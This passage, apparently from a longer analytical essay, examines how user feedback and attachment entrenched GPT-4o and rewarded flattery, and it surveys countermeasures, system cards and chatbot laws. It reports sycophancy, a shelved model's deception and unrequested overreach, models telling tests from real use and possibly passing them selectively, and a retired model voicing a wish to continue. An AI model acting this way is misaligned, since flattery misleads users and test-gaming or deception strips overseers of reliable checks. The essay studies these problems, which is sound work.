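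Users' attachment to a model keeps it in service longer. If protests add 30 days to the normal term of the mildly flattering version, its expected service rises from 65 days to 81. But extra days matter little if few people use the model. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT 190 days after GPT-5 replaced it as the default. If 0.1% of users had chosen GPT-4o on each of those days, their combined use would equal one day of use by 19% of ChatGPT's users. The share was probably higher at first, but even an average of 2% would equal less than four days of use by all users.

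By this criterion, training and GPT-4o's place as the default gave flattery far more of its influence than the campaign did. The campaign may have had a larger effect by influencing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which far more people used. That effect counts in favor of flattery only if the newer models took on the flattery along with the warmth.

### Other products that people have defended

Customers have defended many products that have no ability to flatter them. Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985 and brought the old drink back within three months because people complained. Lai mentions several online protests against changes to social media, including #RIPTwitter and the Reddit "blackouts".

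Habit alone could explain much of this. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* compares people's resistance to changes in AI behavior with their dislike of new user interfaces, citing GPT-4o as an example. Some complaints from August 2025 seem to fit this comparison. One user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) thought the new model struggled with reasoning and wished the earlier one were still available.

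But people can get used to a curt model as easily as to a warm one. Habit therefore leads users to defend whatever behavior a model already has, flattering or not, whereas attachment leads them to defend the behaviors that produced it. One way to tell habit from attachment would be to compare GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI removed from the menu at the same time. If regular users of o3 had protested at the same rate as those of GPT-4o, habit would be the better explanation. Lai's sample can't be used for this comparison because every post in it carried a hashtag about GPT-4o.

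Some evidence suggests that habit was not the only cause. In a post quoted in Futurism's *Selling Shovels*, Altman wrote that people's attachment to AI models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. People rarely react to a redesigned menu as strongly as the student, cited by Lai, who told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

Unlike a soft drink, an AI model can also discuss its own withdrawal with users and help them write complaints about it, and its developer adjusts it every few weeks to raise its ratings. But popular products have always been hard to withdraw, and AI companies may simply have found a faster way to make products that are.

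### Whether users know what is good for them

Perhaps GPT-4o's defenders wanted to keep the model because it suited them. Wu's study, which apparently covers the same #keep4o posts as the campaigners' analysis, breaks down their reasons. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count toward two of these.

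*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that research on attachment supports reading the protest as grief rather than as a rational assessment of lost capability. But it could be both, since people also grieve for good friends, and their grief isn't evidence that they misjudged the friendship.

All this is consistent with the argument about entrenchment, because a model that does its users good is also hard to remove. But user feedback may protect a harmful model just as well. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 1.5 million conversations between users and Anthropic's Claude. The researchers used software to look for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. They call this "disempowerment potential" because they usually couldn't see what the user did next.

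Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got thumbs up more often than the baseline. Some people sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Even a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher.

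Sharma and colleagues allow that the ratings might reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else, in which case some of these users got what they wanted. Users may well be good judges most of the time, but a company can't tell from a thumbs up whether the user judged well.

### The company's goals

OpenAI wanted people to come back, measured whether they did, and rewarded answers they liked. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the alignment problem is upstream of the model*, argues that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to form relationships and keep users engaged, that the model did so, and that the company was surprised by the consequences. One could conclude that the process involved goals at every stage.

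OpenAI wanted people to keep using ChatGPT, but not to insist on GPT-4o. As Willison explains, one purpose of GPT-5 was to get rid of the confusing menu of models. The system would pick a model for each prompt, and people who had stayed with a year-old default would get something better. Users' attachment to one model worked against this plan. Altman seemed a bit surprised by the backlash, according to Platformer, even though OpenAI had been tracking such attachment for about a year.

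Users' attachment had made the model hard to change as well as to remove. When the company began switching sensitive conversations to other models in September 2025, users reacted so strongly that Nick Turley published an explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduces.

Doctors face a similar problem with antibiotics. They prescribe the drugs to cure patients, and resistant bacteria become more common as a result. The bacteria have no goals, and the doctors' goal of curing patients doesn't explain the resistance, which defeats that goal.

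The comparison has a limit, because bacteria can survive an antibiotic whatever the doctor wants, while GPT-4o came back only because OpenAI chose to restore it. GPT-4o's entrenchment didn't require the model to have a goal, but it did depend on OpenAI wanting to keep its customers, and it lasted only as long as OpenAI thought they were worth the effort.

### Weak selection, and a model retired anyway

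Weak selection is enough to favor flattery, as the earlier calculation showed, but the objection succeeds against the claim that models are becoming better at resisting removal as such. A decision to keep or retire a model provides at most one bit of information. GPT-4o went through two such decisions in ChatGPT, with opposite results. Even if a company made ten of these decisions a year and based them all on users' loyalty, they would provide at most ten bits, and real companies also consider cost, safety and performance.

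Entrenchment makes a model harder to remove, but companies sometimes remove one despite great difficulty, so GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026 is a less serious objection than it looks. OpenAI had already taken on some of that difficulty by running an old model for six more months and accepting the legal risk.

Still, the retirement shows that the entrenchment was temporary and weakened as the number of users fell. GPT-4o would be a case of strong entrenchment only if OpenAI had wanted it gone, tried again to remove it, and given up.

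### The link to gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humanity could lose control of its future without any AI seeking power. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, so they can't neglect human needs completely.

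If AI takes over these roles, both kinds of influence weaken. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some oil-rich states. People's loss of influence in one area can also spread to others, as when companies use AI profits to influence laws and public opinion. In the worst case, people can't regain control or even meet their basic needs.

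AI can become entrenched without planning to. Firms adopt it to keep up with competitors, states to keep up with rivals, and individuals because they find it useful or kind.

The GPT-4o case resembles this account in two ways. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to turn to AI for affection, patience and understanding, which many can't easily get from other people. GPT-4o's users often described doing this. Kulveit and colleagues also give current examples of incentives that push society toward AI, including some people's self-interested efforts to reduce the stigma on intense relationships with AI. Parts of the #keep4o campaign later took up this cause. Wu's category for users' rights and AI governance, which covers about 10% of the posts clear enough to analyze, includes complaints about stigma among many other topics.

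However, the case can support only a very small part of the account. In August 2025, customers complained and the company reversed its decision, which is ordinary human influence. Six months later, people at the same company decided to retire the model and did so. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a future in which such decisions no longer depend on people. GPT-4o illustrates, at most, how people following ordinary incentives can make an AI system harder to remove without anyone planning it. It provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace most human labor, whether a loss of influence in one area will spread to others, or whether the result would be permanent. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress, which a dispute over one aging model can't test either.

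Sharma and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest a step that might connect chatbots to the larger account: before AI systems compete with people directly, people working with AI will compete with people working without it. If the teams with AI win, and their human members have let the AI make their value judgments, more and more of society's work could drift away from what people care about.

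Their data give this idea some support, since some users do hand over such judgments. Among conversations with user feedback, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. But the kind of person who leaves feedback may have changed over that year, and Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. They also studied single conversations, which can't show whether anyone lost influence over an economy or a state.

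A less emotional kind of dependence would fit the account better. Forethought points out that developers write software that depends on a model's behavior, such as its refusal to help with blatantly harmful requests, and that changing the behavior would require changing the software too. If hospitals, courts and tax offices came to rely on one model in this way, it could be very hard to remove even if nobody was fond of it.

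## Measures that weaken the loop

Dependence on a model is easier to prevent than to undo. OpenAI reversed the April 2025 update in about a day, before many people had got used to it, but needed six months and two attempts to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Measures against the loop can act at any stage, from the training reward to the model's retirement. Most of them also change which behaviors the loop selects for.

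### Changing the training reward

The simplest measure is to give user feedback less weight. In the earlier example of a user with a bad plan, training moved the model toward candor as long as this weight stayed below about 0.56.

A low weight on user feedback protects much less well when no other reward opposes the behavior. Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but one is warmer and scores 0.8 higher with users. With β at 0.5, as before, and a user weight of 0.1, each round of training multiplies the odds of the warmer answer by 1.17. A model that started out giving that answer 30% of the time will give it 33% of the time after one round and 49% after five rounds that build on each other. Meta's chatbot said goodbye nearly three times as often with a weight of 0.1 on hearts as with none.

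After the rollback, OpenAI said it would refine its training and system prompts to steer the model explicitly away from sycophancy. Adding the missing penalty for flattery would counteract user feedback that rewards it, but only when the scoring system detects the flattery.

OpenAI also planned to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. It could, for example, ask people weeks later whether the chatbot's advice had worked out. The novelist who spent her savings on printing would then rate that advice after the bill arrived. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification, so it is hard to know how much changed.

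Long-term outcomes take months to measure. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks. If it had judged each update by how users were doing six months later, it would have released two more before getting the result. A user's satisfaction after six months would also be hard to trace to one answer among hundreds. Such outcomes are better suited to comparing training recipes than to scoring single answers.

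A more serious problem is that selecting for long-term satisfaction can favor chatbots that keep people dependent. For example, two chatbots might each have 1,000 lonely users. With the first, 400 people make friends and stop using it within six months, and 60% of the remaining 600 are satisfied with it. With the second, only 100 make friends and leave, and 70% of the remaining 900 are satisfied. The second chatbot has more satisfied users (630 against 360), a higher satisfaction rate and better retention, although it helped fewer people make friends.

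Surveying the people who left would help. If all of them are content, the first chatbot has 760 contented people and the second has 730. But a dependent user may sincerely report being satisfied, so the survey should also include questions about life away from the chatbot, such as time with friends or decisions the user regrets. A company would still have to assign people to versions at random to learn whether the chatbot had caused any difference.

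### OpenAI's promises and its record

On May 2, 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would block one based on staff judgment or imperfect measurements, even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle changes.

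The promise about staff judgment most directly addresses what went wrong in April, when users' approval of version HH outweighed testers' doubts. It is also the hardest to check, because outsiders rarely hear about versions that staff block.

Published tests leave more of a record. OpenAI introduced a test of emotional reliance with the version of its default model launched on October 3, 2025. The test checks for answers that break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. This is useful, but it doesn't measure sycophancy, so a chatbot that praised every business plan could still pass.

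OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) is a system card, a company's report on a model's tests and risks. It covers two models that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in August 2026 and has sections on hallucinations, health and jailbreaks, but none on sycophancy. OpenAI may well test for sycophancy internally, but readers can't tell from the card whether the new models flatter people more than the old ones did.

The card does give scores for emotional reliance and self-harm. A language model plays the user in long conversations designed to provoke failures, and each score is the share of the chatbot's messages that follow OpenAI's rules.

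| Version | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 96.5% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 98.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 96.1% | 90.1% |

Between June and August, the share of messages that broke the rules on emotional reliance rose from 1.1% to 3.9%. OpenAI calls the two versions comparable on this test because only the decline on self-harm was statistically significant. A difference as large as the one on emotional reliance would be significant with about 240 independent messages per version. The test must therefore contain less information than that, perhaps because messages in the same conversation resemble each other, so a tripling of the failure rate can fall short of significance.

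OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol despite the decline on self-harm. It reported that experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed. The decision was defensible because the simulated conversations are deliberately extreme. But as in April 2025, OpenAI gave results from live users more weight than a warning from before the launch. This time, though, it looked for harmful answers in the live experiments as well as signs that people liked the model.

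OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model improved over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. It also says that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. The model did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of staying within its authorized scope and of reporting its own actions, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

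Deception was on the list of launch-blocking concerns from May 2025, so this case is good evidence that OpenAI will stop a release over a model's behavior. It is weaker evidence about flattery, because neither reported reason was sycophancy or emotional reliance. Deception and overreach also make a model worse at its work, so a company has a commercial reason to hold it back. A harder test would be whether OpenAI holds back a model that users preferred in an A/B test but staff found too flattering, and no such case is public.

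### What the tests select for

Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, that the model is markedly less sycophantic than the previous Sonnet model. In about 2,900 test sessions, one model set up scenarios and played the users, and another scored Claude's behavior on several dozen traits. Claude Sonnet 5 also did better than any other Claude model tested on the part of the MASK benchmark that measures sycophantic dishonesty.

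Progress on one model doesn't guarantee progress on the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes that model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. The model more often followed system prompt instructions to assert something it knew to be false, if it judged the falsehood to be mostly harmless. This is a different failing from flattering a user, but it shows that a newer model can be more compliant and less honest.

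Any test that can block a release selects for models that pass it. Suppose that half of a company's overly flattering candidate models flatter people openly and half do it subtly. If the test stops 90% of the open ones and 30% of the subtle ones, it will stop 60% overall, but seven of every eight that pass will be subtle. Georgetown Law cites experts who warn that sycophancy may become more skillful and harder to detect. This could happen without deliberate concealment by any model.

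Models may also behave differently when they can recognize a test. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished evaluations from real use, and that the model mentioned the possibility of a test in 6% of runs of the most realistic evaluation. So far, Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behavior. But the experiments with simulated users showed that a model can learn to behave badly only with certain people while passing the standard sycophancy tests. A model might similarly learn to be candid mainly in conversations that look like tests.

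### The cost of a cooler model

Claude Sonnet 5 gave slightly more of what Anthropic calls "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Testers inside the company found it cooler and more reserved than its predecessor in personal conversations, and outside testers broadly agreed. Warmth did not improve in Anthropic's tests. The company noticed the cooler tone alongside the drop in sycophancy, which fits the link Kirk and colleagues found between warmth and sycophancy.

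How much people lose when a chatbot becomes less warm is disputed. Warmth had no measurable effect on emotional health in one trial, so the average loss may be small. Some people could still lose a lot, such as the carer who called GPT-4o a lifeline, and a chatbot that scolds people may drive them to one that agrees with them. Training that penalizes flattery should also penalize needless discouragement, or it will favor models that disagree to avoid the flattery penalty.

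### Switching models in sensitive conversations

A company can also keep a popular model in place and intervene only where its manner is risky. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a safety router in ChatGPT that could pass sensitive or emotional conversations to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for them. According to Nick Turley's statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), the router chose a model for each message, each switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

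Users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering. 凤凰网 reports that they started a petition asking OpenAI to stop passing off other models as GPT-4o. The switching continued. OpenAI had mentioned the plan beforehand, but this fell short of the openness it had promised in May, because users had to suspect a switch before they would think to ask about it.

False alarms probably made the reaction worse. In a hypothetical example, one message in 1,000 comes from someone at serious risk, and the router catches 90% of these messages but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Only about one switch in twelve then involves a person at risk. The other eleven interrupt people who may be writing a sad scene in a novel or complaining about a boss. The router is paternalistic toward these people, though it may be the most valuable measure in the product for someone at risk.

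The router plausibly helps users, but OpenAI has not published a comparison of how they fared with and without it. The router could also distort the loop. If it sends the hardest conversations to another model, GPT-4o's remaining ratings will come from easier ones, and GPT-4o will look safer than it is. Users may learn to avoid words that trigger a switch. And if OpenAI adjusts the router to reduce complaints, the router will intervene less, whether or not the interventions were justified.

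### Break reminders and chosen personalities

Break reminders are a milder intervention. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, ChatGPT encourages teenagers to take a break after extended use. A reminder may shorten a conversation but does little to reduce return visits. A teenager who logs off at midnight and comes back after school still counts as a daily user, so a company that measures success by daily returns can add reminders with almost no effect on its figures. A company that tests several wordings and keeps the one that reduces use the least will select the reminder that people find easiest to ignore.

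Letting users choose an AI's personality shifts part of the selection from the company to the user. After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI argued that a single default couldn't suit 500 million people. It later cited its new style and warmth settings when it announced GPT-4o's retirement.

Letting users choose their own settings has advantages. People who want a curt assistant can have one, and nobody has to accept the taste of the average user. A deliberately chosen setting is also better evidence of what someone wants than a thumbs up given during a flattering conversation. If people grow attached to a setting that works on every new model, the company can retire old models more easily.

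When users can choose how warm a chatbot is, the people most at risk from a very warm one may be the most likely to choose it. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 users are vulnerable, and that 40 of them choose the warmest setting, along with 160 of the others. Then 20% of the people using that setting are vulnerable, compared with 5% of all users. The company's overall figures could improve because most people are better served, while the vulnerable users get a warmer chatbot than any single default would have given them. Selection would continue within each person's settings, where the company's tests are less likely to detect it. The company could also find it hard to withdraw the setting.

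### Notice, continued access and preserved weights

Measures taken when a model is retired come too late to prevent attachment, but they can make its removal less painful. A notice period lets people save conversations, finish projects and try a substitute. It also gives opponents time to organize, though this may not strengthen their protest. OpenAI removed GPT-4o twice and reversed only the removal it hadn't announced in advance, although far fewer people were using the model by the second removal.

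凤凰网 reports that Anthropic made a broader promise in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly or used widely internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic also interviews it about its development and use, asks for any views on future models, and records the answers.

Retiring a model does less harm if its weights are preserved, because the decision can be reversed. A company that regrets retiring a model can restore it, and researchers can study it later. Users also have less reason to see retirement as a death. One of the last demands of the GPT-4o campaign was a promise to preserve the model's weights. But people who know that a model still exists may keep asking for it.

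A measure rewards attachment mainly if models get better treatment when users are attached to them. Anthropic's promise covers all its released models, so it gives no advantage to those that inspire loyalty. OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o in August 2025 did reward attachment, because OpenAI would not have brought back a model that nobody missed. A fixed rule, such as six months of access to every retired model, would give users most of the same help without encouraging them to campaign.

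Claude Opus 3 is a less clear case. Anthropic retired it in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. In its retirement interview, the model expressed a wish to keep writing down its thoughts, and a few weeks later Anthropic gave it a blog. This was a modest and possibly kind response to uncertainty about whether models have interests. But acting on the wish also put more of the model's text on the internet, where later models can learn from it. If companies regularly acted on such wishes, models that expressed them would have more influence than models that didn't, whatever the wishes reflected. A company could avoid this by treating every retired model the same way or by keeping the resulting text out of training data.

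### Laws on companion chatbots

A company that makes its chatbot less engaging may lose users to a rival that doesn't. OpenAI's "Code Orange" was a response to this kind of pressure. A law can ease the pressure by binding every company, but the first American laws on companion chatbots deal mainly with disclosure and suicide.

New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. Operators must also tell users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours during a long one, that they aren't talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar protocol. It also requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least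 every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep their chatbots from offering rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. This provision addressed engagement design more directly than any other in the bill, but legislators removed it before passing the bill.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character Technologies and xAI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test companion chatbots for harm, especially to children and teenagers. The FTC did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law in these orders. Their answers could include information that outside researchers lack, such as test results that show which behaviors raised retention.

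In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on humanlike AI that go further than other measures. They would forbid providers to design AI with the goal of addicting users, controlling them psychologically or replacing their social contact. Providers would also have to watch for signs of dependence, remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave without obstruction. The last requirement seems to cover the companion apps that pressure users to stay when they say goodbye.

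| Measure | Disclosure | Crisis response | Engagement design |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's law | Yes | Yes | No |
| California's SB 243 | Yes | Yes | Only break reminders for minors |
| US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry | Asks about it | Asks about harm in general | Asks about it, but sets no rule |
| China's draft rules | Yes | Yes, including a human taking over | Yes |

Telling users that they are talking to an AI is unlikely to weaken the loop much. GPT-4o's defenders already knew this, and many of them valued GPT-4o because it was an AI. Crisis protocols may save lives, which is reason enough to have them, but they don't change the ratings and return rates that shape the model.

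A ban on dependence as a design goal can miss dependence that selection produces without anyone intending it, because the company could honestly deny having the forbidden goal. The duty to watch for dependence is more promising because it covers dependence whether or not anyone intended it.

The Chinese draft would also require providers to get a user's separate consent before training on their conversations. This would reduce the amount of user feedback, but it could make the remaining feedback less representative. If users attached to the current model were more willing to consent than casual users, they would be overrepresented in the next model's training data.

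Rules about results would require someone to decide how much attachment is too much. Most people accept that adults should make that decision for children. It is harder to justify making it for the writer with a spinal cord injury who returned to her work with GPT-4o's help, since a monitor that counted hours of use or expressions of affection might have flagged her as dependent.
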